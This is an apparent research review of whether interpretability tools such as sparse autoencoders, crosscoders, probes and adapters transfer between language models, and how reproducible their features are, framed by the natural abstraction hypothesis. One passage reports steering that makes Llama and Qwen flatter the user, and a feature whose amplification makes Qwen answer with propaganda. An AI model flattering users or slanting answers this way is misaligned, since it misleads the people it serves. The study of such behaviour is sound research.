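The evidence for convergence between image and text models has shrunk to a coarse agreement about which things are alike. This weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it weakens the Platonic one. Natural abstractions leave out detail, so two networks can share the concept of a car without agreeing on which two cars are most alike. Agreement is much stronger among models trained on the same kind of data. Six language models ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. These comparisons don't test abstractability, because they measure which features networks share, not how much of the relevant information about the world those shared features contain.

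### Whether agreement comes from the world or from the learners

The gap between image and text models resembles the one in a thought experiment that a critic of the natural abstraction hypothesis has used. Two learners have the same goals and surroundings, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first will form a concept of blue. The critic argues that something similar could happen with almost any concept if the learner's senses were changed enough.

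The critic also argues that a learner's goals affect which concepts it uses. For example, suppose a learner can change the colours in a grid of 36 squares, each black or white at random. If it earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, it will find "top half" a useful concept. If it earns points for a white rim around a black centre, it will use "rim" and "centre" instead. With enough memory, it could store a separate rule for every square and use no such concepts. If learners form the same concepts only when their senses, surroundings, limits and goals are all similar, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that similar systems learn similar concepts.

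Defenders reply that each learner needs only some of the shared concepts. The learner with the black-and-white camera lacks blue, but its concepts of chairs and distances should still come from the shared collection. More capable learners should need more of the collection, whatever their senses. People who are deaf and blind, for instance, can learn and talk about the same objects as everyone else. Defenders also accept that a learner could do without natural abstractions, such as by simulating every particle, but they expect this to take vastly more computation or data.

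The grid is also a poor test of the hypothesis because its squares start out independent. Knowing one square doesn't help predict another, so there is no shared information for a natural latent to summarise, and only the scoring rule determines the concepts. In a photograph of a dog, each patch does help predict the others. The example shows that goals can create concepts that don't reflect structure in the world, but many other concepts could still come from that structure.

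A critique from February 2026 accepts that current networks converge but disputes the reason. Vision models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, with cameras designed for human eyes, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Adding satellite images and medical scans wouldn't remove this human influence, because people also designed those instruments and chose what to record with them. According to the critique, the networks have converged on the world at human scale as people record it. Networks trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might learn concepts with no everyday counterpart.

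The critique extends this to the gas in a box, Wentworth's standard example. Calculating the entropy of a gas involves dividing its possible states into cells, and physics does not determine the size of the cells. But this objection does not apply to the conserved quantities in the example, which stay the same however anyone divides the states.

The point about data is harder to answer, because every experiment described here used material that people had made or selected. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text. The results show that many features remain when the architecture or random seed changes, but not whether those features reflect structure in the world or only in human records of it. This may not matter much for interpreting today's language models, since they learn from human records. It would matter for an AI system that gathered its own data with unfamiliar instruments. Human-compatibility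 could then fail even if all such systems learned the same abstractions.

Other concepts may depend on the kind of mind that has them, as people often suppose love and humour do. Some who expect AI systems to think in alien ways still expect them to have a concept of electrons. They are less sure about "easy to understand", because a system with nothing like effort may have no use for the concept. One reply is that human minds are part of a language model's environment, so to predict how a conversation continues, the model has to track what people find funny or whom they love, even if it has no such states itself. The high score for emotion features in the Pythia models fits this reply, although those features respond to words such as "rage" and may reflect little more than vocabulary.

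### What would count against the hypothesis

Each of these replies makes the hypothesis harder to test. If defenders can attribute every missing concept to a learner's senses, goals or limits, no comparison of two learners could refute the hypothesis.

A fair test of whether different learners form the same concept has to give each of them the opportunity and the need to form it. A programmer who used a laptop for ten hours a day and still lacked the concept of a laptop would be a counterexample, but someone who had never seen one would not. For networks, a counterexample would be two models that learn from the same data and predict equally well wherever a concept matters, although only one of them represents it. Researchers would also have to rule out that the other model represents the concept in a form their tools can't read.

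Evidence that equally capable networks blend the same quantities in endlessly different ways would also count against the hypothesis, which requires the shared concepts to be roughly discrete.

Finally, the collection has to be limited, and researchers could check this in the way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one network has 500 concepts, another has 400, and they share 200, a common collection should contain about

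500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000

concepts. Other pairs of networks should give similar estimates, and if the figure kept rising with each new kind of network, the idea of a fixed collection would be in trouble. The estimate would be too low if all networks favoured the same easy concepts. It also requires a reliable list of each network's concepts, which sparse autoencoders do not yet provide, since two sets trained on the same Pythia model already disagree about some of its features.

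## Whether a tool built on one network works on another

Two networks can arrange their inputs identically and still need different tools. In the earlier gas example, one network has a neuron for energy and a neuron for particle number, and the other has neurons for their sum and difference. RSA gives this pair a perfect score because the distances between inputs in the second network are all the same multiple of those in the first. But a probe trained on one network fails on the other. High similarity scores don't guarantee that a tool will transfer, and researchers have begun to test the tools themselves.

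### Three degrees of transfer

There are three ways to carry a tool from one network to another:

- Repeat the same method on each network, for example by training a new sparse autoencoder with the same recipe, and check whether it finds the same concepts.
- Keep the trained tool and fit an adapter, a small translator that converts the new network's activations into the form the tool expects.
- Apply the trained tool directly to the new network's activations.

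If the natural abstraction argument is right, the same method will work when repeated on different networks. Wentworth's pragmascope would be a single program run separately on each network, and he expects its results to overlap. That overlap matters because a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary for any activations, so getting a dictionary doesn't by itself show that the method has found natural abstractions.

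The argument supports weaker conclusions about adapters, because the natural latent theorems imply only that, under their assumptions, some function translates one network's latent into another's. That function could be extremely complicated. If a simple adapter works, the networks hold the same information in similar formats. They may still share the concepts even if a simple adapter fails.

The argument gives no reason to expect a trained tool to work on another network without an adapter. In the gas example, the adapter only has to take half the sum and half the difference of two neurons, but the probe gives wrong values without it. Layer widths also often differ between networks, and a probe that takes 2,048 numbers as input can't accept the 1,152 that another network produces. Two networks with the same architecture can still need an adapter. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability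 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two separately trained transformers.

### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of 32,768 entries on four language models from different families, each with roughly one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models use different tokenizers, so one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". To align the text, a program extends each model's run of tokens until all four runs cover the same text, then records the activations at the end of each run.

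Every model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of strengths *a* for all the entries, and its own decoder, which turns strengths back into activations. During training, the 128 entries with the largest values of

Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

become active for all four models *m* together. Dividing by the length of each list is essential because the typical size of the activations differs about a thousandfold between models. In a trial without this step, Gemma contributed 93 percent of the total. Half the time, a single randomly chosen model determines the active entries, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with only one model running. Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations and also do so from the other models' strengths, after rescaling. This pushes each entry towards the same meaning in every model.

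In SharedSAE, the models share the numbering of the entries and their descriptions, but not the weights. The encoders and decoders have 478 million adjustable parameters, as many as four separate autoencoders would have. SharedSAE is therefore closer to repeating a method, while requiring the results to line up, than to reusing a trained tool.

That condition cost little accuracy:

| Average over the four models | Separate autoencoders | Shared dictionary, one model running |
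|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Prediction quality recovered | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Shift in next-token probabilities (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.330 |

For the last two rows, Ognev and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction and let the model continue. A recovery of 1 means the model predicts text as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the average activation. The loss is clearest in the last row, where the model's probabilities shift about 20 percent further than with a separate autoencoder.

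When each model ran alone, the strengths of a typical entry correlated at 0.785 between models. Pairing up entries from separately trained autoencoders gave only 0.428, and even two autoencoders for the same Qwen3 model reached 0.770. Training rewarded agreement between the models, so the 0.785 correlation alone is weak evidence of shared concepts. The small loss in reconstruction is better evidence, because forcing unrelated models to use the same 128 entries should have made reconstruction much worse.

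Describing the entries was harder. In a sample of 100 entries, a single shared description met the standard for clarity in only 10.6 percent of the cases tested, although separate autoencoders did no better, at 4 to 10 percent. In another check, the researchers labeled 90 entries using each model's examples separately, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of them. However, they had mostly picked entries that were widely used and well correlated. Only 15 of the 90 concerned abstract topics or patterns of discourse, and the rest concerned words, phrases and grammar.

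The researchers also steered the models by adding an entry's direction to the activations while the model wrote. With 12 entries, moderate steering increased the share of continuations that expressed the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength increased it by 30 to 42 points but made the text noticeably less coherent. Random directions changed it by at most 4 points. Steering toward geology worked in all four models, but entries for month names and citation years worked in none. Those failures don't show a problem with sharing, since an entry can detect a word without making a model produce it. The shared dictionary scored 0.28 on whether changing an entry changes the behaviour its label describes, and the separate ones scored 0.32 to 0.41, but the differences were not statistically significant.

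### Reusing a trained tool through an adapter

Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached further models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. When they left out one of the four original models and attached it later, the frozen dictionary explained about 98 percent as much of its variance as the model's own autoencoder did. The figure was 97 percent for Qwen3.5-2B, although three quarters of its layers use a form of attention absent from the original models. Attaching a model still requires a large amount of training, since the new encoder and decoder contain about 134 million parameters for a model with layers of width 2,048.

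They also tried a real adapter, a linear map from the new model's activations into Qwen3's. Qwen3's part of the dictionary then encoded and reconstructed the mapped activations, and a second linear map converted the reconstruction back into the new model's activations. For Gemma, the strengths of the entries still correlated at 0.722 with those in the other models, but the reconstruction retained only 69 percent of the variance that Gemma's own autoencoder explained. A linear adapter was therefore enough to identify many of the features, but it lost much of the rest of the activations.

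In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) gave each model two linear adapters, one into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and one back out. All models share two small nonlinear networks in between. They fitted this system to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using activations from halfway through each model. They then froze the system and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only OLMo's two adapters on unlabelled text. About 10,000 positions in the text were enough.

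The simplest of the three tools tested was a set of probes for nine properties, such as refusal, toxicity and emotion. A probe's score is how often it ranks a random example with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the four original models, the shared probes averaged 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained on each model separately. The shared probes averaged 0.959 on OLMo, which wasn't used to train them. Some of these tests were too easy, though. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a probe could score well by detecting the type of text. The anger and joy examples came from the same dataset, and scores on those were lower, between 0.81 and 0.89. The bias probe scored 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other models.

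A single sparse autoencoder trained in the common space also transferred between models. For the same text, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features, including when one of the models was OLMo. But putting the autoencoder's reconstruction back into a model increased its prediction error by two to six times as much as using an autoencoder made for that model. Kim and colleagues report that the shared version retains 94 to 99 percent of the usefulness, but their baseline is setting the activations to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

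The third tool, a natural-language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B, describes activations in words. The researchers trained a classifier on its descriptions of Qwen2.5's activations to tell which of the nine groups a text came from. The classifier was right 95.3 percent of the time on Qwen2.5 itself, 88 to 94 percent on the four original models and 84.9 percent on OLMo. Most of OLMo's shortfall came from the sentiment texts, of which the classifier recognised only 6 percent. The sentiment probe had scored 0.968 on OLMo in the common space, so the information had reached that space and was lost between there and the written description.

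These results cover only models that passed an entry test. The researchers fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to Llama's and used it to pick out the activation for the same text from 4,096 possibilities. This worked at least 98 percent of the time for four of the nine candidates. It worked less than 5 percent of the time for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, so the researchers rejected them. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference gave the same split. The researchers later added ten more models with up to 15 billion parameters without difficulty, but all came from families already represented in the system (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon).

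The rejections are the strongest evidence here that formats differ too much for a simple tool, but they don't show that the rejected models lack the concepts. A smaller Gemma 3 model fitted well into SharedSAE's dictionary when it had its own encoder, although that experiment used a different layer and a different method. The linear map may also have failed for a mundane reason, such as a few extremely large activations swamping the rest. Either way, nobody can yet use this system to inspect the rejected models.

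### Features that belong to one model

A dictionary trained to find features that models share may miss features found in only one of them, which might matter most to a safety researcher. Training an ordinary crosscoder favors entries that help to reconstruct both models, which discourages features specific to one. To find those features, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary into one part that helps to reconstruct both models and two parts that each help to reconstruct a different one.

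They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, using middle layers and 100 million matched positions for training. The divided crosscoder explained 81.7 percent of the variance, the same as an ordinary one. A crosscoder can explain much less than an autoencoder trained on a single model. Ognev and colleagues' ordinary crosscoder for their four models explained 57 percent of the variance on average, against 83 percent for separate autoencoders. For Gemma, the crosscoder explained only 23 percent.

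The shared part of the dictionary can also translate a direction from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, which they had found without the crosscoder. No single feature in the dictionary was close to this direction, but they took the closest shared features and averaged the matching directions in Qwen. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced very similar flattery.

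The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's own part. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had an unexpected one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The DeepSeek model had a similar Communist Party feature, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not independent confirmation.

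To check that such a feature belongs to only one model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model, then steered both models. A language model judged whether the effects were alike. The political and copyright features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. However, most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and tests on artificial data showed that the method labels some shared concepts as exclusive. Repeated training runs also did not always find the same features. With Llama and Qwen, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in two or three.

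A feature is exclusive here if the other model has no matching direction, though that model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can presumably describe the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that makes it adopt them. These features probably reflect how developers trained their models, so they are only weak evidence against convergence on concepts of the physical world.

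Nobody can yet say how many features are exclusive to one model, because the count depends on the tool. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved a fixed share of the dictionary for such features, so their crosscoder was bound to produce some. SharedSAE is biased toward shared features. When Ognev and colleagues checked the candidates without its rule for selecting active entries, they found that only 24 of 32,768 features responded in just one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

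### Whether an explanation carries over

Interpretability researchers also want to explain how a network computes its answer, and they would save much work if an explanation of a small model also held for a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether it does without first working out the explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

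To turn this definition into a test, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm. In each round, they take one variant of each of the two networks and ask whether each network's internal representations are closer to its own variant or to the other network, after the best linear translation. If *n* is the number of rounds and *s* the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

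congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round has two comparisons. If the two networks are interchangeable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *s* is about *n* and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of these networks sort the list, and others look for duplicates by counting. Pairs that use the same algorithm scored high, pairs that sort in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs that mix sorting with counting averaged 0.01.

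They then used a task that other researchers had already explained in several language models. The model is given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". Earlier work had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

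On this task, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B count as equivalent, so a researcher could study the small model and apply the explanation to the larger one, which is more than fifteen times its size. But making the variants requires knowing which components matter, and Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit studies for this. For a large model that nobody has studied, the researcher would have to find the circuit first, which is a good part of the work they hope to avoid.

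The result also limits how useful natural abstractions could be for interpretability tools. GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers and both identify the right name, but they do so in different ways. A probe for the recipient might therefore transfer between them even though an explanation of how one model finds the recipient does not.

Trott asks what it would even mean for two networks to have the same component. A claim about an attention head could hold in another network with respect to what the head does, when it appears during training, where it sits, which other components it works with, or which region of the space of weights it occupies. He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. For each head, he averaged the attention that each token in a sentence pays to the one before it:

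R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token *i* to the previous token, and *n* is the length of the sentence.

Trott applied this to nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. In nearly all of them, a strong head of this kind emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all seeds and sizes, although larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. A tool that looks for a head by its behaviour could therefore find it in each of these networks, while one that relies on its position would often fail. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model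 depends on them.

### The world, the text or the design

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts successes like these, but shared training text could also explain both them and the similarity scores. The models' training text very likely overlaps, since developers draw heavily on the public web.

Ognev and colleagues tried to rule this out. They had trained their dictionary on educational web pages, and when they retested it on Wikipedia, the typical correlation between models was 0.72, only slightly lower than before. They concluded that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the shared training text. The result shows that the dictionary is not tied to the pages used to build it. But it doesn't explain why the models are alike, because the language models' own training text stayed the same and probably included Wikipedia.

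The design of the transformer is less likely to explain all of the agreement, because Qwen3.5 joined the shared dictionary despite its different form of attention, and many features of a transformer had close matches in a Mamba model. But all these networks pass a running sum of vectors from layer to layer, which may lead them to store features as directions that can be added together.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the world, the text and the design independently, which they could do with simulated worlds. In World 1, touching objects always have the same temperature, and their colours are random. In World 2, colour and temperature swap roles. The temperature of a group of touching objects is therefore a natural latent in World 1 but not in World 2. A program describes thousands of scenes from each world in English and in an invented language with its own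 words and grammar. Researchers would train a network on the English descriptions of World 1, build a dictionary of its features, and try to use that dictionary on two other networks.

| Second network | If a shared world explains transfer | If shared text explains transfer |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, invented language | The entry for group temperature carries over | Little carries over |
| World 2, English | Entries for words and grammar carry over, but not group temperature | Most entries carry over |

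Fitting the same adapter to an untrained network would show how much of any success comes from the adapter itself. Repeating the experiment with a recurrent network, and with a network that does not keep a running sum, would test the effect of network design. A harder version would be to move a dictionary from a language model to a network trained only on video, which shows many of the same objects without the text.

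## How clean the concepts extracted from ordinary networks are

A dictionary of features is worth reusing on another network only if it correctly describes the network it came from. Researchers have mostly tested this on sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary language models, and the results depend heavily on what they count as recovering a concept.

### What the training objective assumes

A sparse autoencoder's training objective weighs the error in reconstructing the activations *a* against a penalty on active features:

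L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · S(f)

In the oldest version, the penalty S(f) is the sum of the feature strengths. Newer versions often enforce sparsity with a rule. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest strengths for each input, sets the others to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* strengths per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets strengths below it to zero.

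All of these versions assume that concepts are directions and that few are present at once. They also assume that the sparsest accurate description is the one the network uses, although no term in the formula depends on what later layers do with the activations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how the last assumption can fail. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries could have one for each colour and each shape, but a dictionary with nine could have one for each combination, such as "blue square". If blue and square each add a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other, the six-entry dictionary represents a blue square with two strengths of 1, for a total of 2, while the nine-entry dictionary uses a single strength of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the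 activations perfectly, so the smaller total gives the nine-entry dictionary the lower loss, even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. The activations only ever contain the sum of the two features' directions, which is itself a direction.

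### Training the same autoencoder twice

If a dictionary lists what is in a network, a second training run should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding even though it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, because two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach a similarity of even 0.2.

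Two dictionaries of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses features a researcher would want to know about.

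Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature *i* in one dictionary, they estimated

pᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a match for feature *i*) / 95

Most features fell near one end of the scale. In a TopK dictionary with 64 active features per token, 52 percent recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

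| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Recur almost always | Recur almost never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionary also explains the least variance, so part of its stability may come from leaving out whatever is hard to identify. But JumpReLU comes close to TopK in accuracy with about a third as many unstable features, which means much of the instability comes from the tool.

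The unstable features also matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still damaged the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones. Automatically written descriptions of the unstable features often referred to fragments of words, while those of the stable features more often referred to phrases and grammatical roles. This is reassuring for somebody who wants a general picture of the network, but less so for a safety researcher, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens has little effect on predictions on average, even if those few tokens are important.

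### More data and crowded neighbourhoods

Autoencoders might disagree simply because they have seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, they found:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, close match | ReLU, close match |
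|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

"Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and a close match also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. Reproducibility improves with more data, but much more slowly than reconstruction, which was already close to its final level at 25 million tokens. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction looked good would have a dictionary whose individual entries were still changing.

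The comparison is with one larger run, so it does not show how well two runs on 500 million tokens would agree. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for much longer, the share of features that almost never recur fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain why more data may not be enough. Two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if four conditions hold. These include that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot make the solution unique. If a concept can be divided equally well in several ways, two runs may divide it differently however much data they are trained on.

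Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a single training run can be used to predict which features will recur in other runs. They trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M and measured each feature's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected isolated features to be more stable because every run would have to learn them, while different runs could learn different features in a crowded region.

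Stable features, which reappear across training runs, tend to be in more crowded regions than unstable ones. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is in the more crowded region about 82 percent of the time. Firing frequency identifies the stable one only 61 percent of the time. One explanation is that crowded regions contain concepts the network must learn in every run, while isolated features are left over from the random starting weights. A direction that has barely moved from its random start would have few close neighbours and no counterpart in another run.

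Lim and colleagues tested whether features match only because crowded regions contain so many directions that one is always close enough. They compared when matched features fire. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, and for the next-best match it was at most 0.03. The matches therefore appear to be the same features and not merely neighbours.

Even so, the result depended on how many features the tool allowed to be active per token. With 64 active features, 64 percent of the dictionary was stable, but with 256, only 3 percent was. Most features never fired at the 256 setting, and only about 16 percent of those that did were stable. The activations being reconstructed had just 512 dimensions, so 256 active features are hardly sparse.

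### What recurs when single features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run's dictionary and used them to approximate the unstable features in another's. This worked about as well as using the second dictionary's own main directions. The unstable features from different runs seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

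The same effect appeared in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in arbitrary directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they found in the plane recurred from run to run only about a quarter of the time and matched the known ones poorly, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs.

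For the real network, GPT-2, the finding is weaker than the word "subspace" suggests. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features effectively fill 59 to 65 percent of its 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, and the stable ones fill about 80 percent. A tool that could only place a concept somewhere within 450 dimensions would give a researcher little information. The region would have to separate into many smaller ones, each with its own meaning, before it could serve as a list of concepts.

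The firing correlations that Lim and colleagues report are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' findings, although Lim and colleagues present the correlations as evidence that shared subspaces do not explain stability. The correlations concern stable features, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain unstable ones.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues say that for this choice not to matter, the units would have to be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They call such units canonical.

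A dictionary's completeness can be tested by inserting features from a larger dictionary into it. New features usually improved the reconstruction, while features that duplicated something already there usually made it worse, because the same information was counted twice. In one comparison for GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. When one of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

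Researchers tested whether the features could be broken down further by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 features as a combination of about four components, drawn from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein was broken down into components for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words that start with "E". A language model given descriptions of a feature's components could pick the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the components explained only about 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

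These results show that enlarging an autoencoder's dictionary will not produce a single correct list of concepts. They are less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which requires different learners to arrive at the same concepts but does not require those concepts to be indivisible. "Einstein" is a good concept even though Einstein was also a scientist and famous. For the hypothesis, the dictionaries' incompleteness matters more than the divisibility of their features. That incompleteness is partly due to size, since about 70 percent of the features in one small dictionary also appeared in five larger ones. A pragmascope would need a reason to stop at "Einstein" instead of "scientist" or "blue square", and autoencoders do not provide one.

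### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows in two ways that a dictionary can misrepresent a network and still score well on standard tests.

The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The autoencoders had exactly the right number of entries and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, but three other types recovered almost none. One of those three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

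The researchers then turned to real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one baseline the decoder's directions were fixed, in another the encoder's weights were, and in the third the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance. These baselines scored nearly as well as autoencoders trained without restrictions:

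| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a known concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are only partly random. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. In the baseline with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. So the experiment shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that the directions are right, but not that trained autoencoders find nothing.

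Stability across seeds is a better check. A dictionary of fixed random directions would fail it, since every seed gives different directions. Dictionaries whose directions can move only a limited distance from where they start should fail it too. If two directions start at right angles and both move as far as allowed towards the same concept, their similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Gerasimov and colleagues applied the check to a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Its features still received plausible automatic descriptions, but hardly any were stable across seeds. The trained and random networks both processed ordinary text, so the statistics of the text alone cannot explain the stability of the trained network's features, which must depend on something GPT-2 learned.

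### Concepts shaped like curves

Some concepts may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues mention a group of features in a GPT-2 dictionary that form a loop for the days of the week. The days follow in order and Sunday is next to Monday, so each day is naturally described as a position on a circle. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, which can also be a surface or have more dimensions.

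An autoencoder can approximate a circle by covering it with short arcs and giving each arc its own direction. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and only one feature may be active at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is 0.5. With eight it falls to 0.15, and with 24 to about 0.02. Each extra feature reduces the error a little, although the network has only one concept here.

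Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They treat training as the division of a fixed number of dictionary entries, N, among the concepts in a network. If concept *i* occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ entries, training minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

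where Lᵢ is the remaining loss on that concept. For a concept that is a simple direction, one entry is enough and further entries are useless. A curve can keep absorbing entries. Suppose that pᵢ falls with rank as i^(−(1 + α)) and that the loss on every concept falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of different concepts that receive any entries grows only as

N^((1 + β) / (1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, a dictionary a thousand times larger would cover only about 316 times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was the only curved one, and a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million concepts because most of the other entries represented the curve.

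Nobody knows whether this happens in real networks, because the true frequencies and shapes of the concepts are unknown. The details of the shape matter. Michaud and colleagues found that autoencoders stopped adding entries early when the artificial points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. If a real dictionary had covered a simple curve with thousands of entries, many of them would be nearly identical. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their dictionaries for Pythia-70M, but those had only 8,192 entries, and the problem should be worst in very large dictionaries.

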